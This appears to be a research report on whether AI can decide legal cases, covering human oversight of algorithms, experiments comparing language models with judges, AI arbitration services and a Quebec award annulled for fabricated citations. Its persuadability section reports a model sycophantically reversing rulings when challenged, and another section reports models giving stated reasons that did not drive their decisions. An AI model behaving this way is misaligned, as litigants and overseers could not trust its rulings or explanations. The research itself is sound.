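People may become less vigilant as a machine becomes more accurate. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, found that those working with lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. So an overseer may catch a smaller share of errors as the machine makes fewer of them. If the machine's error rate drops to 2% and the overseer now catches only a fifth of the errors, the override adds more errors than it removes once the overseer overturns more than about 0.4% of correct results, a limit few people are likely to stay within.

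### Should the law rely on human oversight?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, in which officials can override the output, understand how the algorithm produced it and weigh other information. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm, and they tend to use that power badly. Explaining an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training.

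Second, Green argues that oversight rules make faulty algorithms acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it does not trust by promising that a person will catch the mistakes, then blame that person when one gets through. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores may inform only sentences that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use them.

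Some guidance reasonably treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a warning sign that decisions are really automated, but reducing agreement would be a bad target. If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases and an official overrides it in 5%, at least three of every five overrides must be mistakes.

Green proposes conditions for adopting an algorithm rather than letting machines decide alone. An agency would have to justify the algorithm's use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting it. Such evidence would be hard to supply for AI tools that draft legal documents. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) identifies the two rates that matter: how often people accept correct output (1 − f in the formula) and how often they catch incorrect output (c). Williams finds no body of evidence on either for legal work. The second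 rate must also vary a good deal with the type of error. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation, but would have to redo the research to find a precedent that the model left out, because nothing in the draft points to it.

A natural reply to Green is that oversight fails because agencies give officials too little time, information and authority to do it well. Some evidence supports this. Green acknowledges that staff using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate, overrode many of its errors. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a hotline tool of this kind while a glitch was causing it to miscalculate some scores, which let them test whether staff noticed. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but staff did not follow it uniformly.

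The bail research suggests that authority matters less than information or time. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority to overrule the algorithm, and most of them made decisions worse by using it. Information mattered more, since the better judges did well by using facts the algorithm did not, but the weaker judges had the same reports. The studies did not vary how much time judges had, so they do not show whether a half-hour hearing would have made the weaker judges good ones.

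An agency could instead let only its best officials override the machine, but identifying them is difficult because it takes many cases to tell skill from luck. The 62 judges had heard an average of about 600 cases each, yet Angelova and colleagues considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show which ones were better than the algorithm.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

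The formula counts every error equally, but some errors are more serious than others. In the earlier example, the machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and a careful official corrects 10 errors and makes about 20 new ones. The override is worthwhile if the corrected errors are, on average, more than about twice as serious as the new ones. That could easily be true if each corrected error had denied someone essential care and each new one paid for a little more care than necessary. This difference in seriousness is the best argument for an override that works in only one direction, like the Australian Senate's proposal to let assessors correct underestimates of need.

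The bail results also depend on how bad each kind of error is considered to be. Using the Wisconsin data, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad an unnecessary cash bail would have to be for the judge to be preferable to the algorithm. The judge was better if an unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to prevent a violent crime. Someone who considers a violent crime ten times worse than an unnecessary bail could not tell from these data which to prefer.

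An average can also hide whom the errors affect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants, with or without a risk score. The score reduced the probability of prison for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised it for relatively poor ones from 45.8% to 61.2%, a difference that the overall rate would mostly have hidden.

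Human and machine errors may also coincide, which limits what an override can correct. Suppose an official and a machine each get 10% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, and in principle an official who knew when to step in could correct all the others. If they rely on the same incomplete file, both might be wrong in 8% of cases, and no override could bring the error rate below that. The machine's output can also cause errors to coincide. The same checklist describes a tool for distinguishing types of liver cancer that made pathologists more accurate when its prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

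The strongest case for an override is that a person may have information the machine lacks. The formula averages over all cases, but an agency could allow overrides only when the official has a relevant fact that the system never received. Suppose 40 of 1,000 cases involve such a fact, and 12 of the machine's 20 errors are among them. If the official may intervene only in those 40, corrects 9 errors and makes 1 new one, the total falls from 20 to 12. With the unrestricted override in the table, the total would be about 30.

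It is hard to decide which facts should count. The mid-Atlantic city's algorithm did not consider whether a defendant lived in another state, so a judge could have cited an out-of-state address as new information. Weaker judges did rely on it, though it was a poor predictor of who would misbehave. An agency would have to use later outcomes to check which kinds of fact had led to better decisions, and those outcomes would again be missing for anyone whom an override kept in jail.

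## How well do language models decide legal cases?

In experiments, the best language models apply the law more reliably than American judges when a legal question has a clear answer. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs of one case, while 61 federal judges gave it only about half the time. Models are much less dependable on hard questions, where competent lawyers disagree. On these questions, a model's decision can change with the skill of the advocates or the order of the arguments, and models from different companies can give opposite advice on the same facts.

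With bail, researchers can at least check whether a released defendant came to court, but no later event shows whether a ruling on a contract or an appeal was right. Several researchers have therefore given models and people the same adapted case and varied a few details. A decision-maker who follows the law should respond only to the details that matter legally.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution also needed to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

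The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges read an earlier ruling that did not require specific direction, which supported upholding the conviction, while the others read one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was only persuasive, so judges could lawfully depart from it, but the defendant's conduct after the war had little or no bearing on the legal question.

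The defendant's character had a large effect on the judges, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's latest model when they began. They ran each of the case's four versions 25 times. GPT-4o's decisions differed most from the judges' when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time. When the precedent was the same but the defendant was unsympathetic, every judge upheld the conviction.

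GPT-4o ignored sympathy, but it followed precedent less closely than the study's main result suggests. It upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent favoured that outcome, and in roughly three-quarters of runs when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards agreeing with the lower court. The precedent had a larger effect on 91 law students who had decided the same case. They upheld the conviction about 92% of the time when the precedent favoured doing so, and 60% of the time when it favoured reversal.

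Each version of the case had only about eight judges, so the exact percentages for the judges are unreliable. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because the trial judgment, which averaged 164,000 words, was too long for it to process at once, and it had to rely on its own summaries. Its 100 runs measure how consistently one model decides, rather than how 100 different judges would decide.

### Which state's law governs a car accident?

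In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary dispute than a war-crimes appeal, which few judges ever hear. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to choose which state's law applied.

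Half of the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The others placed the judge in South Dakota, where a more flexible standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. The friends never lived in the state where the accident happened, so the rule and the standard gave opposite answers.

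Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same papers to GPT-5, which chose the expected law in all 200 runs. The judges chose it 52% of the time. Their results for each version allow a more detailed comparison:

| Court | Accident | Law expected | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 88% | 100% |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 67% | 100% |
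| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 65% | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 26% | 100% |

Each row is the average of two versions, one with a sympathetic passenger and one with a sympathetic driver. The mean of the rows is above 52% because some versions had more judges than others.

In both studies, an "error" is any answer other than the one the researchers thought the law required. That definition works for Wyoming, where the rule leaves almost no room for argument, but it is doubtful for South Dakota. There, a court must consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official commentary says only that a shared home state is likely to be the most important connection. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all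 took place there. Posner and Saran, who used the definition only for consistency with the earlier study, are not sure that such a decision was wrong.

The fairest comparison is therefore under the Wyoming rule, where GPT-5 scored 100% and the judges about 77%. That gap is large, but less than half the size of the gap in South Dakota, where some of the supposed errors may have been lawful uses of discretion.

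Even under the rule, the judges were more likely to depart from the law when it required the cap. Overall, 31% of them applied the cap, though 46% should have under the researchers' reading of the law. Many probably thought it unjust to take half a million dollars from a badly injured woman. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, including the Kansas court in 2019, after the experiment. Other judges made mistakes, most often about where the passenger lived.

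The judges also worked under time pressure and without the clerks and colleagues who help them in real cases, so they would presumably make fewer mistakes in practice. The experiment did not replicate the finding that judges favour sympathetic people. Making the driver a drug dealer or a paramedic had no clear effect on the judges or on GPT-5.

Posner and Saran ran seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92%, GPT-4o at 90%, o4-mini at 79% and Llama 4 Maverick at 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed the law only half the time. GPT-4.1's result is more worrying because it applied the South Dakota standard correctly every time and never applied the Wyoming rule. It seems to have chosen the law of the shared home state whatever the court's own law required. Its average score alone would have looked like guessing, but if Wyoming had made its decisions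 binding, it would have decided every case of this kind wrongly.

### Law against justice

Legal scholars call a judge who decides cases using only legal materials a formalist. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to morality, policy and their own preferences, and many realists think this is often good. By this classification, both the models and the law students are formalists.

Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The short cases involved a conflict between a legal rule and the fair result in the circumstances. People tended to balance the two. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to decide by justice. Asking for reasons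 or supplying precedents affected the human participants but made little difference to the models.

A model that switches so completely gives a lot of power to whoever writes its instructions. An agency might want an official to apply a deadline strictly but excuse someone who was in hospital, and most officials would understand this without being told. A short instruction to "follow the law" could make the models that Katz and Zamir tested refuse every such person, while an instruction to be fair could make them ignore the deadline altogether.

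More specific instructions have had limited success in making models decide cases as people do. Katz and Zamir told models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, which made them somewhat less rigid but still far more rigid than people. In the war-crimes case, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account. It mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 federal judges, it predicted 18 votes to uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so it missed the effect that sympathy actually had.

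One likely reason is that models learn about judging from what judges write. Judges rarely admit in an opinion that they felt sorry for someone, so their opinions make judging look more formalist than it is. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner called this gap the "paradox of the official story".

Whether formalism is a fault depends on the kind of decision. Posner and Saran suggest that judges' departures from the letter of the law may help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public. This is a serious argument about appeal courts, which deal with situations that no legislature foresaw. It is weaker for parking penalties and tax assessments, where an official who quietly departs from the rules is more likely to be treating two people differently than improving the law. Legislators can also write room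 for hardship into a rule, as England has done with the "compelling reasons" provision for parking penalties. A formalist model that applies such a provision has to consider the hardship.

### Does the better advocate win?

A good judge has to be open to argument without simply siding with the more skilful lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how far models' decisions depend on who argues the case.

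Researchers chose 15 real appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A split decision suggests that competent lawyers can reach either result. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote a total of 1,200 short arguments covering both sides of every case. In each trial, a program picked a case at random and gave the judging model the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers ran 24,000 trials on 20 judging set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

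The random assignment separates the advocate's skill from the merits of the case. Every advocate argued the stronger side about as often as the weaker one. If the judging model paid no attention to the quality of the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability as the distance from an even split:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p is 50/200, or 0.25, so the better advocate wins 25 percentage points more often than chance.

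The strength of the advocates affected the rulings in all 20 set-ups. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judging model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the harder to sway, with averages of about 60–63%. DeepSeek's chat model produced the most lopsided result.

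A low score can be misleading, because a model that decided at random would also give each advocate half the wins. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score. In a separate test, each model first decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading a single argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 7–19% for the large models from the three leading companies. The large models seem to have judged the cases independently of the arguments, while GPT-5-nano apparently could not tell which of two competing arguments was better.

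Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. It rarely changed its answer when it saw the opposing argument with a fresh copy of the case, but it did so 55–66% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its own decision in the same conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which models acquire in training. An agency that let disappointed applicants dispute decisions directly with the model would run this risk, and persistent applicants would benefit. Hearing from both sides largely removes the risk, but many benefit and tax decisions have no opposing party to reply.

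Some persuasion is desirable, since a good advocate may raise a point that the judge would have missed. The study found signs of this. An advocate that had seen the arguments from the real appeal beat the same model without them in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins. Models were also generally easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones, probably because they know American law better, which suggests that they respond to legal content as well as to style. But the judging models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, while neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments did, so the models were evidently responding to something that these graduates did not value.

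The study had no human judges, so it cannot show whether people are harder to persuade than models. Better lawyers presumably win more often before human judges too, since clients pay so much for them. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) worries that persuadable models would favour whoever can afford the best advocate, and would worsen existing inequality if they were easier to persuade than people. Cheap AI advocates could instead reduce inequality by giving a tenant and a landlord arguments of similar quality, but both would need to know which advocate to use and avoid poor ones such as GPT-4o.

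### Unstable answers

A model may also decide the same hard case differently when nothing relevant has changed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 a set of legal disputes and asked which side should win. They repeated each question word for word, with the randomness setting at zero. Posner and Saran report that some models still gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions.

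Newer models appear to be more consistent. When Suttle and Lillis repeatedly asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide split appeals without any arguments, the models gave their usual answer 89–97% of the time. The two studies measured stability differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. On the easier question of the car accident, GPT-5's answers did not vary.

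Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The winner changed in 11–18% of trials for those three models, and in 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. Ordinary randomness may explain part of this. A model that gives its usual answer 89% of the time will give different answers in up to about 20% of pairs of runs, enough to account for all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes at its lower reasoning setting. Randomness does not account for the changes by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting, where it gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments but changed the winner in 18% of trials after the swap.

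The cause makes little difference to the losing party, who could have won on another run. A court could reduce the problem by running each case several times in both orders. If the model always gave the same answer, the parties would at least know that chance had not decided the case. If the runs split seven to five, a majority vote would make the outcome more repeatable, though not more correct. The court might do better to send such a case to a person, as Posner would prefer in close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

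Slight rephrasing can also markedly change a model's legal answers, according to work by Choi and by Waldon and colleagues that Posner and Saran cite. Posner and Saran's own result for GPT-5, however, held when they changed the instructions. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for interpreting a term in a contract or statute. That conclusion is too broad for questions as clear as the Wyoming rule, but the evidence on split appeals supports it for hard cases.

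### One dispute, different models

Two litigants with identical cases may get different results because their courts bought different software. The largest differences between models appeared in a study of contract advice by Rizner and Krzus, which Rizner summarises in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. They asked five models whether someone should break a contract to take a better offer if the other party would receive full compensation. Economists call this an efficient breach. Some lawyers see it as a legitimate choice to pay instead of perform, and others see it as breaking a promise.

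Across 158,388 decisions, the models disagreed almost completely about whether to advise breaking a contract. With its basic instructions, GPT-5 always advised it, a Gemini Pro model did so 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Every model correctly calculated that a breach would become profitable at about $2,001, so their disagreement was about whether one ought to breach.

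Telling the models to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 more willing to advise a breach by 24 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro less willing by 21, and had no effect on GPT-5. The same instruction can therefore make one model more suitable for a task and another less suitable.

This study tested how models advise a client, not how they judge a case. A judge would usually have to decide what the other party is owed after a breach, and the models might well agree about that. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, although it isn't obvious how the company would gain from this result. The finding is most relevant to decisions that depend on a value judgement, such as whether a penalty is proportionate or an excuse is good enough, because the choice of supplier then partly determines the policy.

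Rizner suggests that parties who expect to use AI could name a "model of record" in their contract. The same idea would suit a public agency, which could fix the exact model version it uses and publish which one it is. Otherwise, people who apply a week apart might get different outcomes because of an update. A later version may also be worse at a particular task, since GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4o and did much worse on the car accident case.

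### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Language models write good legal opinions. Posner and Saran read all of GPT-5's opinions and found them clear, accurate and well written. In the war-crimes study, three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision, while GPT-4o never did. But Suttle and Lillis occasionally saw a model rule for one side after giving reasons that seemed to favor the other.

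The first of Posner's three obstacles to replacing judges with AI is that a model's plausible arguments may not be what led to its decision. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, the precedent stopped having any clear effect on its decisions, yet 89% of its opinions still cited precedent. Someone who read only the opinions would have thought the precedent was important.

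Judges' written reasons can also omit what influenced their decisions. Spamann and Klöhn found that none of the judges' written reasons mentioned the defendant's character, although it had influenced their decisions far more than the precedent they discussed. The judges may have concealed this influence or been unaware of it, but in either case their opinions were no more reliable than GPT-4o's as a guide to what caused the decision.

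In a single case, the cause of a decision largely does not matter, because an opinion is meant to show that the law supports the result, and an appeal court tests the legal argument rather than the judge's state of mind. The cause matters more when a system decides thousands of cases, because people use its published reasons to predict how it will treat them. If the reasons have no connection with the results, a person could meet every condition in them and still lose. An appeal would not reliably fix the problem, since correcting a flawed argument may leave the real cause of the decision in place.

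Models have a practical advantage over judges in that an agency can check whether an improper factor changed the result. If a losing party suspects that their occupation counted against them, the agency can rerun the model on the same file hundreds of times with only the occupation changed. A judge suspected of disliking a party's accent or occupation cannot hear the case again with no memory of the first hearing. Rerunning the model does not reveal its reasoning. The agency would also have to keep the exact version of the model and let outsiders test it, and somebody would have to think of the right factor to vary.

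### What counts as better than a judge?

Accuracy is the most obvious measure, but it requires an agreed right answer. In the car-accident study, the researchers supplied that answer, and even they could not be sure of it under a flexible standard. Another option is to compare models' answers with actual court decisions. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. A model that forecasts well would not necessarily judge well, because an accurate forecast would reproduce the court's mistakes.

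Consistency is easier to measure, and Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions vary far less than people's. This benefits anyone whose case would otherwise depend on which judge was available. However, disagreement among judges also helps expose errors, because a litigant who loses before one judge can point to others who decided differently. If one model decided every case, litigants would have no conflicting decisions to cite, and the model would probably repeat its mistakes on appeal.

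The evidence on fairness is mixed. Models ignored the sympathetic details in both experiments on judges, but they showed other biases in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), which tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. The models showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect than humans do, meaning they were more inclined to credit victims with better character. Their halo effect from a person's job, employer or qualifications was only slightly smaller. A court could not assume that a model that ignores a defendant's remorse would also ignore a witness's job title.

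The newest models that acted as judges in these experiments, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the most capable. Their successors are probably at least as good at applying clear rules, because the leading models quickly reached 100% on the car accident case. They may also be somewhat harder to persuade, because giving the large models from the three leading companies more time to reason made them slightly harder to persuade in five of six comparisons. Greater ability is less likely to resolve the disagreement about breaking contracts, because all five models already did the arithmetic correctly.

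A court considering a particular model could get better evidence than any of these studies provide. It could give the model and several of its own judges the same closed files, with names and outcomes removed, and ask other judges to assess the decisions without knowing who made them. It could then swap the order of the arguments, or replace a weak submission with a strong one, and see whether the model or the judges changed their decisions more often. If the judges agreed to take part, this would supply the human comparison that the persuadability study lacks.

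## Can an AI issue a judgment or an arbitral award that will stand?

No public court appears to let an AI decide a contested case alone. Arbitration is more open to AI decisions because the parties choose who decides their dispute, but a US court might well refuse to enforce an award that an AI made alone. If an AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator properly reviews and signs it, the award will probably stand. In April 2026, a Quebec court set aside an award because the arbitrator seemed to have left the work to an AI without checking the result.

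### Judges keep the final decision

Estonia has never had a robot judge, though people often cite it as the country with one. The story goes back to 2019, when the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted an AI to decide claims of less than €7,000. In 2022 the ministry denied having such a project and said it was looking for ways to automate routine court procedures.

China's "smart courts" use software to find similar past cases, recommend outcomes and draft documents. But in December 2022, the Supreme People's Court ruled out letting AI decide cases in a judge's place, no matter how advanced the technology becomes, and told judges to use its output only for reference. In a Los Angeles pilot, AI also drafts or recommends, and a judge decides.

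Other courts have put the principle into rules. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) quotes the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which forbid judges to delegate a decision to an assistant or a computer program, whatever its capabilities. Under that wording, delegation would remain forbidden even if a program were proven more accurate than judges. Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines in 2026 that also reserve decisions for judges. On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court of India issued draft regulations on AI, going further than the scattered practice directions common elsewhere, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom*.

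In US federal courts, the obstacle to AI judgments is partly constitutional. Article III of the Constitution gives the federal judicial power to courts whose judges have life tenure and protected salaries (Evans, 2026, *The Silicon Arbiter*). A court could not override this requirement by changing its own procedures. State traffic courts are not subject to Article III, so they would have more freedom to experiment.

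Joanna Smith, a High Court judge in England, has suggested that AI could decide parking and traffic disputes. These disputes suit AI in some respects, because the sums are small, the rules are detailed and many cases depend on a photograph and a time. But in English parking enforcement, most of the human judgement comes after the penalty is issued. If a camera system issued the penalty and an AI also heard the appeal, a driver with an unusual excuse might never reach a person. The idea would be safer if drivers could appeal the AI's ruling to a human adjudicator.

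### The AI Arbitrator

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' agreement, so the rules for judges do not automatically apply to them. But if the losing party refuses to pay, the winner may need a court to enforce the award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), a US law of 1925, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a court judgment. The court must confirm it unless one of a few grounds for cancelling or correcting the award applies, and an ordinary mistake about the law or the evidence is not one of them.

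The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers arbitrations, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The system handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), engineers trained it on the association's construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Evans puts the number of these awards at more than 1,500.

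The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. The claimant pays $2,500 and files a claim online. The other party then has 10 business days to agree to the process. If that party refuses but the contract requires arbitration by the AAA, the case moves to the ordinary procedure and the claimant gets the $2,500 back. If both agree, each side files its arguments and evidence, and the work proceeds as follows:

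| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities | The parties correct or comment on the summaries |
| Appointment | Picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster | The arbitrator discloses any conflict of interest, and the parties may object |
| Case summary | Writes an account of the case, with a timeline and a list of issues | The parties send comments for the arbitrator to consider |
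| Analysis | Analyses the key issues | The arbitrator edits the issues and gives the AI feedback on its analysis |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it |

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes the AI's role in two different ways. Under its rules, both parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". Its page for prospective users, *AI Arbitrator*, says that the tool does not make case decisions on its own. The two statements are compatible if "preliminary" is taken literally. The AI's draft is a recommendation because nothing binds the parties until the human arbitrator signs, and there is no award if the arbitrator does nothing.

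The parties are well placed to notice if the AI has misread an invoice or misunderstood their argument, but they cannot catch errors in its reasoning because they never see its analysis of the key issues or the draft award. Those errors can be caught only by the arbitrator, who must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Five days may be plenty for a small dispute with a short file, but the short deadline also makes approving a plausible draft much easier than rewriting it. Once the award is issued, the parties have 10 business days to ask for corrections, and the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

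It is also unusual for a system to choose the person who checks its work. The rules require the arbitrator to be impartial between the parties, but they do not give the criteria the AI uses to choose. The parties could not tell if it tended to choose people who rarely changed its drafts. Nothing suggests that it does, and the AAA could remove the doubt by choosing at random among qualified arbitrators.

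The AAA estimates that the process costs 35–45% less than its ordinary arbitration and is 20–25% faster. Aceris Law, an arbitration law firm, reports different AAA estimates of 30–50% lower costs and 25–30% less time. Both sets are the AAA's figures for its own product, and neither compares the quality of the awards. It is plausible that the process saves less time than money, because the AI can do little about the parties' deadlines. The other party's response, the claimant's submission, the answer to it and the claimant's reply can each take 10 business days, so eight weeks can pass before anyone drafts an award.

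### Arbitrus, which decides first and answers to people later

Arbitrus is an AI arbitrator built by the start-up Fortuna Arbitration to decide disputes from start to finish. LawSites' *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) reported that a Harvard law student, a computer scientist and a law firm partner planned to launch it on 3 February 2025, at about a tenth of the usual cost. The developers' paper, *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025), puts the usual cost at $100,000 and the cost of Arbitrus at a flat $10,000. The developers hope that private AI arbitration will gradually outcompete the public courts.

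The developers tested Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes. They found no invented material, no incomplete responses and two sources that did not support the point they were cited for. That is a good result for citations, but it doesn't show that the system performs as well as human arbitrators, as they claim. The developers graded their own product, and invented scenarios leave out problems such as missing documents and conflicting witnesses, which make many real disputes hard.

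A case can finish in about a month under the rules that Fortuna Arbitration (2025) published for the service. Each side gets seven days to write, the "hearing" is an exchange of written answers, and Arbitrus should rule within three days of that exchange. It can order the parties to hand over documents, decide which evidence counts and issue temporary orders. It must give reasons for the award only if the parties ask for them in advance.

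Arbitrus gives people a smaller role than the AAA does. A human employee or agent signs each award "on behalf of Arbitrus.ai", and a person must review any ruling that ends a case early, such as a dismissal. For other rulings, the company reserves the right to have someone check the work before the parties see it, but does not promise to. The signature on an Arbitrus award may be only a formality, whereas the person who signs an AAA award must consider the whole draft.

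A losing party can appeal to a human arbitrator or a committee at the company, mainly on the grounds that Arbitrus broke its own rules, invented a case or fact, or relied on irrelevant law or sources. These are faults people expect of language models. Most ordinary errors, such as weighing the evidence badly, are not grounds for appeal. In an example from the rules, Arbitrus finds that someone broke a vase, relying on a video in which the person's face is hidden, and the loser cannot appeal on the ground that the video was too weak. A successful appeal can correct the award or lead to a retrial, but it cannot reverse the decision on its merits.

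Fortuna also sells predictions of how Arbitrus would rule. Before filing a case, either party can pay to learn, for example, that it has an 80% chance of winning. This could be useful, because parties who both know the likely result have less reason to fight. The AAA sells a similar simulation based on its AI Arbitrator. But the party who pays can also learn which version of its argument the system is more likely to accept. A company with thousands of similar contracts would gain more from this than a customer with one dispute. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether giving one side an advance ruling would breach the FAA's ban on partiality.

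### ARIHQ v Santé Québec

The award in ARIHQ v Santé Québec appears to be the first that a court set aside for AI drafting, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The parties had chosen the human arbitrator who issued it, and nobody had agreed to let an AI decide.

Centre de Santé Osman, a care provider in Montreal, claimed about C$1.2 million from the local health authority for the period between signing contracts in August 2019 and receiving its first client in July 2022. The authority refused in 2021. Under the agreement between the government and ARIHQ, the association that represents such providers, a provider had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024, nearly three years later. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

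The arbitrator cited a scholar's article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award to show that a contract may set such a deadline, but none of them existed. The case numbers given for the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. The closest match for the arbitral award was a real decision about a 30-day limit, but that limit came from a statute and not, as the arbitrator had written, from a contract. The arbitrator's reasoning relied on no other case law or scholarship. The other cases in the award appeared only in its summary of the parties' arguments.

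Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the deadline was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law does not let a contract shorten the three years a person has to sue. The Superior Court of Quebec rejected this argument because a court may not correct an arbitrator's legal errors, and because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contractual requirement to give notice within 120 days. The arbitrator may therefore have reached the right result, and could have cited a real precedent for it.

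Their other argument succeeded. A Quebec court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the agreed procedure. Using AI is not a listed ground for annulment, so the judge, Martin Sheehan, had to explain how it broke the procedure. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often realize that their first impression was wrong only when they write. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, and public confidence in arbitration depends on their doing the work themselves. They may use clerks, research assistants and drafting aids, as long as they remain responsible for the reasoning.

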